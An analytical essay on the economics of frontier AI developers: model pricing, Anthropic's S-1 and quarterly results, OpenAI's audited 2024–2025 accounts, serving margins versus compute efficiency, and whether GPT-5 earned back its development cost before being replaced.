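As with the $100 job, the seller of a better model can charge at most its rival's price plus what the extra quality is worth to the customer. If the better model also costs more to run, the seller's surplus shrinks faster than its quality advantage.

Suppose a rival charges $4 per million tokens, and the leader's model is worth $7 more to customers but costs $5 to serve. The leader can charge up to $11 and keep $6. If the rival closes half the gap, the leader can charge only $7.50 and keep $2.50, so losing half its advantage cuts its surplus by 58%.

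How much more buyers will pay for a better model depends on the task. Dubach cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. Customers may therefore soon pay nothing extra for summaries and routine emails. A small advantage matters more for coding agents, because errors accumulate. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time, another gets it right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, the first will finish a fifty-step job 61% of the time and the second 36%. Most programmers would pay a good deal more for the first model.

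### The "no moat" argument and its answer

Investors call a lasting protection against competitors a moat. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) traces the argument that AI companies lack one to a Google memo from April 2023 titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". The argument now is that rivals copy any advantage within months, so each model ends up in a price war with identical products.

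Dubach sees closed models retreating toward the most demanding customers, as large American steelmakers once did. In the 1960s, small mills with cheap equipment began making rebar, the lowest-quality product, and the large steelmakers gave up that market because it earned them little. The small mills then moved into better grades one at a time until the large companies had no safe product left. Dubach also gives two counterexamples. Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025, and Apple takes most of the profit in smartphones with about a fifth of the sales. Both companies made it hard for customers to leave, which he doubts a model developer can do.

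Nicolas accepts that individual models have no lasting protection, but thinks their developers don't need it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, while Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new model every eight weeks. By the time a rival matches one of their models, they are selling a better one. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. In October, closed models handled about 30% of the paid tokens but received 72% of the money.

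The ratio gives too favorable a picture because development costs have to be repaid in dollars, and the extra that customers paid for a million tokens from a closed model fell from 93 cents to 44 cents. Closed models' share of the tokens also fell, from 68% to about 30%. For closed models to collect as much extra money in October as in January, total use on the marketplace would have had to grow almost fivefold. Use may have grown that much, and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price. Among corporate customers, Nicolas reports, Anthropic and OpenAI raised their combined share of AI spending from 67% to 86% in a year. That is better evidence for his view, though a company can have a large share of spending and still make little profit.

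His answer also has a drawback, because a company that earns money only by staying ahead can never stop paying for research. Anthropic appears to see this danger too. According to Mowshowitz, it tells investors in its share-listing documents that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research.

### The facts in dispute

The serving margin is the easiest of these facts to check. Nicolas cites readings of Anthropic's accounts that put its gross margin between 65% and 85%, depending on how they classify payments to cloud partners and the cost of computing for free users. A developer needs about $1.18 of revenue to repay each dollar of development spending at an 85% margin, and $2.33 at OpenAI's 43%. The average sale covers its serving cost at either margin, but the company with the lower margin has to sell almost twice as much to recover the same development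 spending before a rival catches up.

Whether a model earns back its costs also depends on how long it is on sale. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 earned less gross profit in its four months on sale than OpenAI spent on research in the four months before its release. Nicolas would reply that customers stayed with OpenAI and moved to its next model, so the loss on GPT-5 matters less than whether OpenAI kept its lead.

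Falling prices further shorten a model's useful life. Nicolas says the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, and Dubach says fiftyfold. If the decline is steady, after four months a model that had to match the market price would sell for 46% of its original price at the slower rate and 27% at the faster one. Serving costs may fall too, but probably not that fast for a model already on sale.

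Zitron and his critics disagree about what customers will do when they pay the full metered price with their own money. Purchases by startups that live on investors' money don't show this, and neither do purchases made in a year when managers told their staff to use as much AI as possible. Renewals would be much better evidence, especially from companies that have already had an unexpectedly large bill and could have switched to a cheaper model.

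Contracts for future computing determine how much a company would lose by overestimating demand. A company that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them gains from any sale above marginal cost, and so do rivals with similar contracts. If demand fell short, they could all cut prices, leaving Anthropic selling fewer tokens at much lower prices while still owing the $430 billion.

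## What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

The best evidence on whether customers cover a frontier developer's costs is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, filed on October 26. A week later the company added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Auditors have checked the annual figures up to 2025 but not the 2026 quarters (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Zitron obtained leaked copies of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, but for 2026 outsiders have only press figures.

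### Anthropic's revenue and its computing bill

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. Its revenue in the first three months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025.

| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.585 billion | $4.731 billion | $11.555 billion | $16.956 billion |
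| Cost of all computing | About $7.3 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $5.6 billion | $9.863 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | About $0.62 | About $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$2.1 billion (first half only) | −$1.667 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −159% (first half only) | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

Most of these numbers come from the filing, as reported by Sacra and Parekh. Those marked "about" are calculated from totals and growth rates that Sacra and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) took from the filing, and from a ratio for late 2025 in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The amended filing also replaces the third-quarter figures that the press had reported and Mowshowitz used, which were $16.8 billion of revenue and an 11% adjusted margin.

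In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending 48 cents. In the year to that quarter, its computing bill quadrupled while its revenue grew almost fifteenfold.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing bill by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar went on computing, up from 32 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic blames the increase on $5 billion of computing that it bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, according to the filing as quoted by Rijo. It normally orders 12 to 18 months ahead, and *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it needed more than it had expected.

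Anthropic's explanation holds up if the short-notice computing was expensive enough. To keep revenue at $2.08 per dollar of computing, the company would have had to spend about $8.2 billion on computing in the third quarter, $1.7 billion less than it did. Short-notice capacity costing about 52% more than long-term capacity would explain that difference. Dylan Patel's figures suggest an even larger premium, since he says SpaceX has sold capacity for at least $25 million per megawatt, while the usual range is $10 million to $15 million. The whole decline could therefore be the result of ordering too little capacity in advance. Anthropic still had to pay the premium, and it will face it again whenever demand exceeds its forecasts.

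Contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions also took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If customers would have used just as much at the old prices, almost all of that money would have been surplus, and the adjusted margin would have been nearly 18% instead of 15%. Some customers would presumably have used less, so this is an upper limit on how much the price cuts reduced the margin.

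### Three results for the same quarter

Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The figures differ because each subtracts more than the one before it.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | +$2.5 billion |
| Matching employees' donations to charity with company shares | −$2.0 billion |
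| Pay in shares and any other excluded items | About −$1.1 billion |
| **Operating result** | **−$0.567 billion** |
| Change in the value of notes and similar contracts | −$21.936 billion |
| Interest and everything else, combined | About −$0.8 billion |
| **Net result** | **−$23.291 billion** |

Anthropic subtracted the cost of the expensive short-notice computing before arriving at the adjusted profit, so it does not appear as a separate step. That cost is why the adjusted margin fell. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss.

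It seems fair to set the donation charge aside when judging whether software buyers pay enough, because its size depends on how many shares employees give away, not on the cost of building or running a model. Pay in shares should still count, because issuing new shares reduces the existing owners' stake. An engineer who receives $300,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares costs those owners $600,000. If Anthropic had to replace the shares with cash, its adjusted profit would shrink by their value. Leaving out only the donations gives an operating margin of about 8%, which is probably the best single figure for the quarter.

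Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, account for $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months. Anthropic sold these notes to investors to raise money. Suppose an investor lends $100 under a note that will convert into a fixed number of shares, and the company's value then doubles. The company now owes shares worth $200, so it must record a $100 loss, although it pays out no cash. The faster Anthropic's valuation rose, the larger its reported losses became. Mowshowitz says the notes have in effect already converted, so losses on this scale should not continue.

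Headlines tend to use the net loss anyway. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company "lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion", though it mentioned the accounting charge for the nine-month figure. Anthropic spent $1.03 for each dollar it earned, of which 58 cents went to computing, 18 cents to share pay and donated shares, and 27 cents to everything else (salaries, marketing, payments to cloud partners). A reader who saw only the quarterly sentence might conclude that it spent more than two dollars.

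### Compute efficiency is not a serving margin

Anthropic calls its revenue divided by its computing cost "compute efficiency". The figure was 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. A figure above 1 means customers paid more than the company spent on all its computing.

The $1 that Anthropic spends for every $2.08 it takes in includes the computing it uses for research and training, so the ratio of 2.08 does not imply a margin of 52%.

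A hypothetical company that earns $100 and spends $30 on serving customers and $20 on research computing has a compute efficiency of 2 and a serving margin of 70%. If it doubles its research computing to $40, its compute efficiency drops to 1.43, but its customers are as profitable as before, with a serving margin of 70%. Stopping research would raise its compute efficiency to 3.33.

Converting between compute efficiency and serving margin also requires the share of computing costs that comes from serving. If that share is s and compute efficiency is E, the serving margin is 1 − s ÷ E.

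| Share of computing that serves customers | Serving margin, Q2 2026 | Serving margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81% | 77% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 80% | 62% | 53% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

Dylan Patel's estimate that frontier developers use about 40% of their computing for customers gives a margin of 77% in the third quarter, close to the 75% in Amodei's example. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the 77% depends entirely on Patel's estimate. The calculation also assumes that all computing capacity costs the same per unit. If Anthropic used most of its costly short-notice computing to serve customers, serving them took more than 40% of the computing bill, and the margin was lower.

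The bottom row does not depend on anyone's estimate. Even if Anthropic had used every chip to answer customers' requests, it would have kept 42% of its third-quarter revenue after paying for computing. Since it also trained models that quarter, its real serving margin was higher.

The same method gives a much less reassuring answer for 2025. Anthropic spent about $7.3 billion on computing that year and had $4.585 billion in revenue, so revenue covered the cost of serving customers only if serving them took less than about 62% of the computing. It probably did, but the totals aren't enough to establish that, and doubts about the company's margins in 2025 were reasonable.

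Anthropic does not report how many tokens it processes, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of the capacity it has ordered is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI companies' disclosures, want regulators to require these figures. American oil and gas producers have to report their output and their average price and cost per barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly think AI companies should report the equivalent figures, using an agreed definition of a token.

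The omission matters because testing the recoupment condition requires separate figures for the price, the serving cost and the number of tokens. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. It could have achieved that by selling 47% more tokens at the same average price or almost three times as many at half the price. If the cost of serving a token stayed the same, its total serving cost would rise by 47% in the first case and nearly triple in the second.

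### OpenAI's accounts, line by line

OpenAI divides its costs by purpose. Its computing appears under several headings, which makes it easier to estimate what serving costs but harder to see the total computing bill. The accounts that Zitron published, which the Financial Times verified, give these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 times |
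| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 times |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 times |
| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion | 2.7 times |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 times |

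Zitron reported in his headline that OpenAI's losses had increased nearly eightfold, comparing net losses of $5.09 billion in 2024 and $38.53 billion in 2025. Those figures exclude the share of each year's loss assigned to outside owners of some of OpenAI's businesses. The 2025 figure also includes a $41.55 billion charge for the rising value of investors' claims on the company, similar to the one in Anthropic's accounts. The operating loss, which is calculated before both adjustments, grew by a factor of 2.4 while revenue grew by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

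OpenAI's gross margin also rose, from 28% to 43%, so it made more gross profit on each dollar of sales. Of the $9.4 billion in revenue it added in 2025, it kept about 48% after the added cost of revenue.

OpenAI's accounts appear to conflict with Altman's statement in August 2025 that the company would be very profitable without training costs. Even without its entire research and development expense, which covers much more than training, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025. Its gross profit was $5.57 billion, and sales and marketing alone cost slightly more. Altman might have meant a measure that excludes pay in shares, which would make the claim easier to defend. His narrower statement that OpenAI was profitable on inference fits the accounts much better.

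Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing, charged it $17.2 billion in 2025. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of this as research and development, $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, $527 million as sales and marketing and $42 million as administration. Zitron thinks most of the research and development portion went to training.

These charges allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's compute efficiency. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, a ratio of 0.76. The true ratio could be higher if some of the payments were not for computing, or lower if OpenAI also bought computing elsewhere. Anthropic's ratio that year was about 0.62, so OpenAI does not seem to have been less efficient than Anthropic. Anthropic moved ahead in 2026, when its revenue grew several times faster than its computing bill.

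### Free users and cloud partners

The two companies' gross margins are not directly comparable, partly because of how they account for free use. Suppose a company earns $100 from paying customers and spends $30 serving them and $20 serving free users. Its gross margin is 50% if it records the $20 as cost of revenue and 70% if it records the $20 as marketing. Its operating profit is the same either way.

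Lovely relayed a report that OpenAI counts this computing in its cost of revenue, while Anthropic lists it separately. Microsoft's charges to OpenAI support the part about OpenAI, since only $527 million of them went under sales and marketing. OpenAI can't have recorded much of the cost of free use there unless it bought the computing from another supplier. Moving the whole $527 million into cost of revenue would lower OpenAI's 2025 gross margin only from 43% to 39%.

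If OpenAI does count free users in its cost of revenue, its margin on paying customers must be higher than 43%. If a third of that cost went on free users, paying customers would have cost $5 billion to serve, and the margin on them would have been 62%. OpenAI would still have had to spend the other $2.5 billion on free users, and could not have used that money to repay the cost of a model. The company has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan, which could cover some of the cost of serving free users.

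For Anthropic, the classification affects any gross margin that analysts calculate but not compute efficiency, which counts all of the company's computing, including whatever free users consume. The 42% minimum for its third-quarter serving margin therefore already accounts for free users. Free use is also likely to matter less for Anthropic, which has concentrated on business customers, than for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

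Sales through cloud companies also distort the revenue comparison. Many customers buy Anthropic's models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI accounts for some of its sales through cloud companies differently, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cautions that the two revenue totals are not directly comparable.

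For example, a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and the request costs the seller $30 to serve. If the seller records the full payment as revenue, its gross margin is 70%. If it records only the $80 it receives, its gross margin is 62.5%. The seller is left with $50 either way, so its operating margin is 50% under the first method and 62.5% under the second. The first method therefore makes the company look larger and its gross margin look better, but makes its operating margin look worse.

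Strauss and O'Reilly say that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces, and that the company does not disclose what it pays each partner. If 40% of third-quarter revenue came through the marketplaces and the partners kept a fifth of it, Anthropic's own share would be about $15.6 billion instead of $17 billion. Its compute efficiency would fall from 1.72 to 1.58 and its minimum serving margin from 42% to 37%, leaving a smaller surplus.

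### Does revenue cover serving?

Both companies pass this test. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have covered its computing costs even if all of that computing had served customers, and after a generous allowance for cloud partners. OpenAI's 2025 revenue covered its cost of revenue with 43% to spare, and that cost apparently includes serving users who pay nothing. OpenAI also passed in 2024, by a smaller margin.

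These results are averages, so particular products, such as flat-rate plans, could still lose money. Metered use brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, which limits how far losses on subscriptions can lower its overall margin. Subscriptions together made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If they had a serving margin of minus 50%, metered sales would need a margin of 96% to bring the overall serving margin to about 65%. That is implausibly high, so if the overall margin is 65%, subscriptions probably don't lose that much. If it is lower, they might.

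### Does revenue cover everything the companies spend?

Covering all current spending is much harder, because that includes the year's research on future models. Anthropic first did so in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million, or about 8 cents per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of the year. Strauss and O'Reilly note that $2.4 billion of interest more than covered this loss, leaving aside the large accounting charges. The interest comes from investing the $130 billion that shareholders and lenders put in, so it doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover the company's costs.

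The cash figures are more favorable. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Pay in shares and donated shares reduce operating profit but use no cash, which accounts for a good part of the difference between operating profit and cash flow. Tully found that Anthropic's capital spending was also low, at $482 million in the first half, because cloud companies had bought most of the chips.

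The second-quarter profit is a poor guide to Anthropic's normal finances. Revenue rose 144% that quarter, while computing costs rose only 64%. Amodei has said that AI companies make a profit when demand exceeds their forecasts, which appears to be what happened here. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent most of its additional revenue on more computing capacity, bought at high prices. With more time to order computing, the company would have paid less for it, but it might also have spent more on research in the second quarter and reported no profit.

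Changes in accounting will make later results harder to compare with these. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service, and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom. Accounting rules treat such leases more like investments, with the cost spread over time. Under American rules, a company that leases equipment may have to record part of its payments as interest, which it subtracts after calculating operating profit. If $100 of cloud services became a lease with $85 of equipment cost and $15 of interest, operating profit would rise by $15 even though Anthropic had paid the same amount. Compute efficiency might improve for the same reason.

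OpenAI is much further from covering its spending. It had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned. Anthropic spent about 85 cents on the adjusted measure. The companies may exclude different items from their adjusted figures, and Anthropic's way of recording cloud sales raises its revenue, but neither difference is nearly large enough to close this gap. OpenAI spent roughly $21 billion in the quarter, and Anthropic spent $14.4 billion.

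OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue has fallen from $1.60 in 2025 to $1.09. Part of that fall may come from the adjustment, since the 2025 figure is an operating loss and excludes nothing. But the average quarterly loss has roughly doubled, from $5.2 billion to $10.9 billion, so investors have to supply more money each quarter.

A large loss relative to revenue does not have to be permanent. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's adjusted margin was minus 159%, about the same as OpenAI's operating margin for all of 2025. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's adjusted margin had risen to plus 10%. Its revenue had grown fourteenfold, while its computing bill had nearly quadrupled. OpenAI is starting from much higher revenue, so it is unlikely to repeat that growth.

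The revenue OpenAI needs to break even depends on its margin. If it held spending on research, marketing and administration at the third-quarter level and kept 43% of each extra dollar of revenue, it would need about $25 billion more revenue per quarter, bringing its total to three and a half times the current level. With a 60% margin, it would need $18 billion more.

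## Whether a model sells for long enough to repay its development

Company totals can't show whether any single model repaid its cost, because they mix income from several models with spending on the next one. Sevilla and colleagues attempted a detailed public calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that it earned back only about 40 cents of each dollar of development spending before OpenAI replaced it.

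### The GPT-5 calculation

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, so GPT-5 and its minor update, GPT-5.1, were the company's main models for about four months. Because OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, Sevilla and colleagues counted everything the company sold in those months, including older models and all ChatGPT subscriptions. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December. They used an average of roughly $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over the four months.

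That figure is consistent with other evidence. In *OpenAI's First Half Results*, Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported revenue of $4.3 billion for January to June, which leaves about $8.8 billion of the audited 2025 total for the second half. GPT-5 was on sale for 69% of that half, and 69% of $8.8 billion is about $6 billion.

To estimate the cost of serving GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues started from press reports that OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for inference, which implies an inference bill of $8.8 billion for the year. They assigned 47% of that bill to GPT-5's months, matching those months' share of the year's revenue. Adding $0.2 billion for networking and other equipment brought the serving cost to $4.3 billion, which they round to $4 billion. The gross profit was therefore about $2 billion, or 30% of revenue.

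OpenAI spent an estimated $15 billion on research and development in 2025. The estimate of GPT-5's development cost includes only the part spent between April 16, when OpenAI released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch, or about $5 billion.

At $2 billion of gross profit every four months, repaying $5 billion of development spending takes ten months. With the unrounded figures, a gross profit of $1.8 billion and development spending of $5.3 billion, it takes just over a year. To repay that spending while GPT-5 was on sale, OpenAI would have had to keep 87 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs, almost three times what it did keep.

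Sevilla and colleagues give a 90% range of 25% to 45% for the gross margin. Repayment takes a little over fourteen months at 25% and eight months at 45%, and even eight months is nearly twice as long as GPT-5 had. After also subtracting the costs of marketing, administration and the staff who run the service, they estimate a margin of minus 5%, with a range of minus 30% to 10%. A margin of minus 5% leaves nothing to repay development, and even at 10%, repayment would take three years.

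### The judgment calls

The result depends most on what counts as GPT-5's development. If only the final training run counts, and it took a tenth of the research computing in those months, the cost was about $0.3 billion and GPT-5 repaid it in three weeks. If OpenAI's research in the four months before o3's release also counts, on the grounds that GPT-5 learned to reason from earlier models, the cost is more than $9 billion and repayment takes nearly two years. Sevilla and colleagues chose a start date between these extremes, and say they may have substantially underestimated the cost.

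The division of staff pay between running the models and research matters less than it seems. OpenAI gave employees an estimated $6 billion of shares in 2025, on top of salaries estimated to average about $310,000. The analysis assigns 40% of staff costs to running the models and 60% to research, to match the split of computing. If only 20% went to running the models, operating costs during the GPT-5 period would fall by about $0.6 billion, but development spending would rise by about $0.5 billion because more staff pay would count as research.

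OpenAI had reportedly agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or about $1.2 billion over the GPT-5 period. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because they see it as dividing profit between two owners, and because Microsoft also pays some revenue back to OpenAI. Counting the full 20% would cut the gross profit to $0.6 billion and lengthen repayment to three years. Leaving it out makes sense if the question is whether models in general can pay for themselves, but OpenAI could not use money it owed Microsoft to repay GPT-5's development cost.

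Free users took up 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving capacity, according to press figures that Sevilla and colleagues used. If these users had cost nothing, GPT-5 would have earned about $3.7 billion but would still have needed six months to repay its development, which is too long.

### The same sum with audited figures

The accounts that Zitron published in June 2026, five months after the study, confirm its revenue figure but give different figures for both costs. The table uses Sevilla and colleagues' shares of the year for GPT-5.

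| | Sevilla and colleagues | Audited 2025 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Serving cost | $4.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Gross profit | $1.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Development spending | $5.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Time to repay | 12 months | 11 months |

The lower serving cost shortens repayment by almost four months, and the higher research bill lengthens it by a little over two. About $1.7 billion of the increase in the year's research bill is computing, since OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research while Sevilla and colleagues had allowed $8.9 billion for all research computing. The rest is presumably pay and data.

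Another correction shortens the repayment time. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 35% of the year's research spending to April 16 through August 7, which is only 31% of the year's days. Spending was rising, so those months should account for slightly less than their share of the days, about 29% at the growth rate the study assumes. Using 29% lowers development spending in the audited column to $5.5 billion, and repayment then takes about nine months.

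The cost of revenue in the accounts may already include Microsoft's share. If it includes the whole 20%, OpenAI's margin before paying Microsoft was about 63%, and GPT-5 would have needed a little over seven months to repay its development, based on the table's figures.

Higher marketing costs, by contrast, reduce the estimated profit. Sevilla and colleagues allowed only $0.5 billion for marketing, based on a press figure of $300 million for all of 2024. When a later report put the first half of 2025 at $2 billion, they guessed that it included computing for free users. But the audited figure for 2024 is $1.11 billion, so the $2 billion looks like ordinary growth. GPT-5's share of the 2025 marketing bill would be about $2.7 billion, enough to use up the gross profit. After administrative costs, OpenAI would have lost about $0.8 billion in those months before spending anything on research.

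GPT-5 does not repay its development within four months in any of these versions, unless the final training run is the only cost counted. Whether it eventually does depends on its sales after that.

### How long the leaders stayed ahead

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, arguably overtook GPT-5 after fifteen weeks. New models then took the lead faster, at least on the tests run by the group METR. These tests measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. The hours in the table are for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

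| Model | Released | METR result | Overtaken by | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 3.7 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | GPT-5.2 | Under a month |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 5.9 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | About two months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | | |

A gap of an hour on this test may be noise, so the two shortest leads are doubtful. Other tests might also rank the models differently.

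Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 between February and early December 2026, so the first four were each succeeded after at most two and a half months on average. Faster progress at the frontier probably shortens these periods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of model abilities rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. If rivals are all moving at twice the speed, a lead of a given size should last about half as long.

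A later deadline for repaying development costs comes when an open-weight model matches the closed one, because many firms can then sell the same ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones at cybersecurity tasks. Under most versions of the GPT-5 calculation, OpenAI would still have been repaying the model's development costs after a lag of that length.

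OpenAI's sales kept growing after it lost the lead. Its monthly revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December 2025 to $2.1 billion in February 2026, after Google and Anthropic had both released strong rivals. Sevilla and colleagues extended their calculation to cover GPT-5.2's first three months. By then, the whole GPT-5 family had earned about $4 billion in gross profit against development costs of more than $7 billion. It had recovered at most about 57% of its cost after seven months, compared with 34% for GPT-5 alone after four. At February's rate of about $700 million a month, recovering the remaining $3 billion would take just over four more months. OpenAI had already released another model, GPT-5.3 Codex, in February.

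A company can hold the lead for much longer than any of its models can. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in late 2026 that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which let it dominate the frontier for a while through a series of models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it has since taken OpenAI's place. How long a company leads probably matters more to its income than how long any one model lasts.

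### What development money buys

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on computing and $4.6 billion on staff. They put data at about $1 billion, including practice environments for reinforcement learning and payments to human experts, networking and similar costs at $0.6 billion, and offices and administration at $0.4 billion. If final training runs used a tenth of the research computing, as they did in 2024, they accounted for about 6% of the total.

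Final training runs cost less than their publicity suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip per hour, the run would have cost about $350 million.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). The method Denain and Wu used for Chinese developers can be used to estimate what a run of that size would cost. One of the chips they consider can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps a quarter of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 112 million chip-hours, which cost about $225 million at $2 an hour. Their ranges for price and efficiency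 give $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run that relied heavily on it could cost more.

Even $560 million would be less than 6% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models. The commentator Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that the larger Fable 5 took about three times as many operations, which would cost about $670 million by the same method.

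Most of the remaining computing is used to work out what to put in the final run. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how researchers think up ideas and use computing to test them, so adding only researchers or only computing is of limited use. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling the computing makes progress only 37% faster, while doubling both doubles the speed. The exponents are rough guesses, but they help explain why a company that wants to stay ahead keeps spending more on both staff and computing.

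AI use is becoming part of the research budget. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI pays only the cost of serving the agents, but their use takes up chips that could be serving customers.

Most of the expense comes before the final run, so a company can make a new version cheaply once it knows what works. OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's months, about $20 million a day on the audited figures, would pay for a $225 million run in eleven days. Replacing a model after ten weeks is therefore weak evidence of waste, because the next one may have cost little extra to make.

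### Research that outlives the model

Developers reuse methods, data and software from one model in the next, and sometimes they reuse the model itself. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, OpenAI spread the cost of some of its 2024 research computing over several years, as companies do with equipment they expect to keep using. Anthropic may have reused one pretraining run many times. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Opus 4.8 came from the same run as the original Opus 4, though it also mentions evidence against this. If the guess is right, Anthropic paid for that run once and sold a series of products built on it.

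Whether GPT-5 alone repays its development therefore depends on how OpenAI's research spending is divided between models. Assigning part of GPT-5's share to later models might not make it profitable, because it should then also be assigned part of the spending from earlier models. At the study's growth rate, OpenAI's research spending rises by about a third every four months. If half of each four months' spending is assigned to the next model, $3.4 billion of GPT-5's $6.7 billion moves to its successor, but about $2.5 billion moves to GPT-5 from its predecessor, leaving $5.9 billion to repay. If each model instead shares the previous year's research spending equally with two others, GPT-5's share is $5.2 billion, twice its gross profit.

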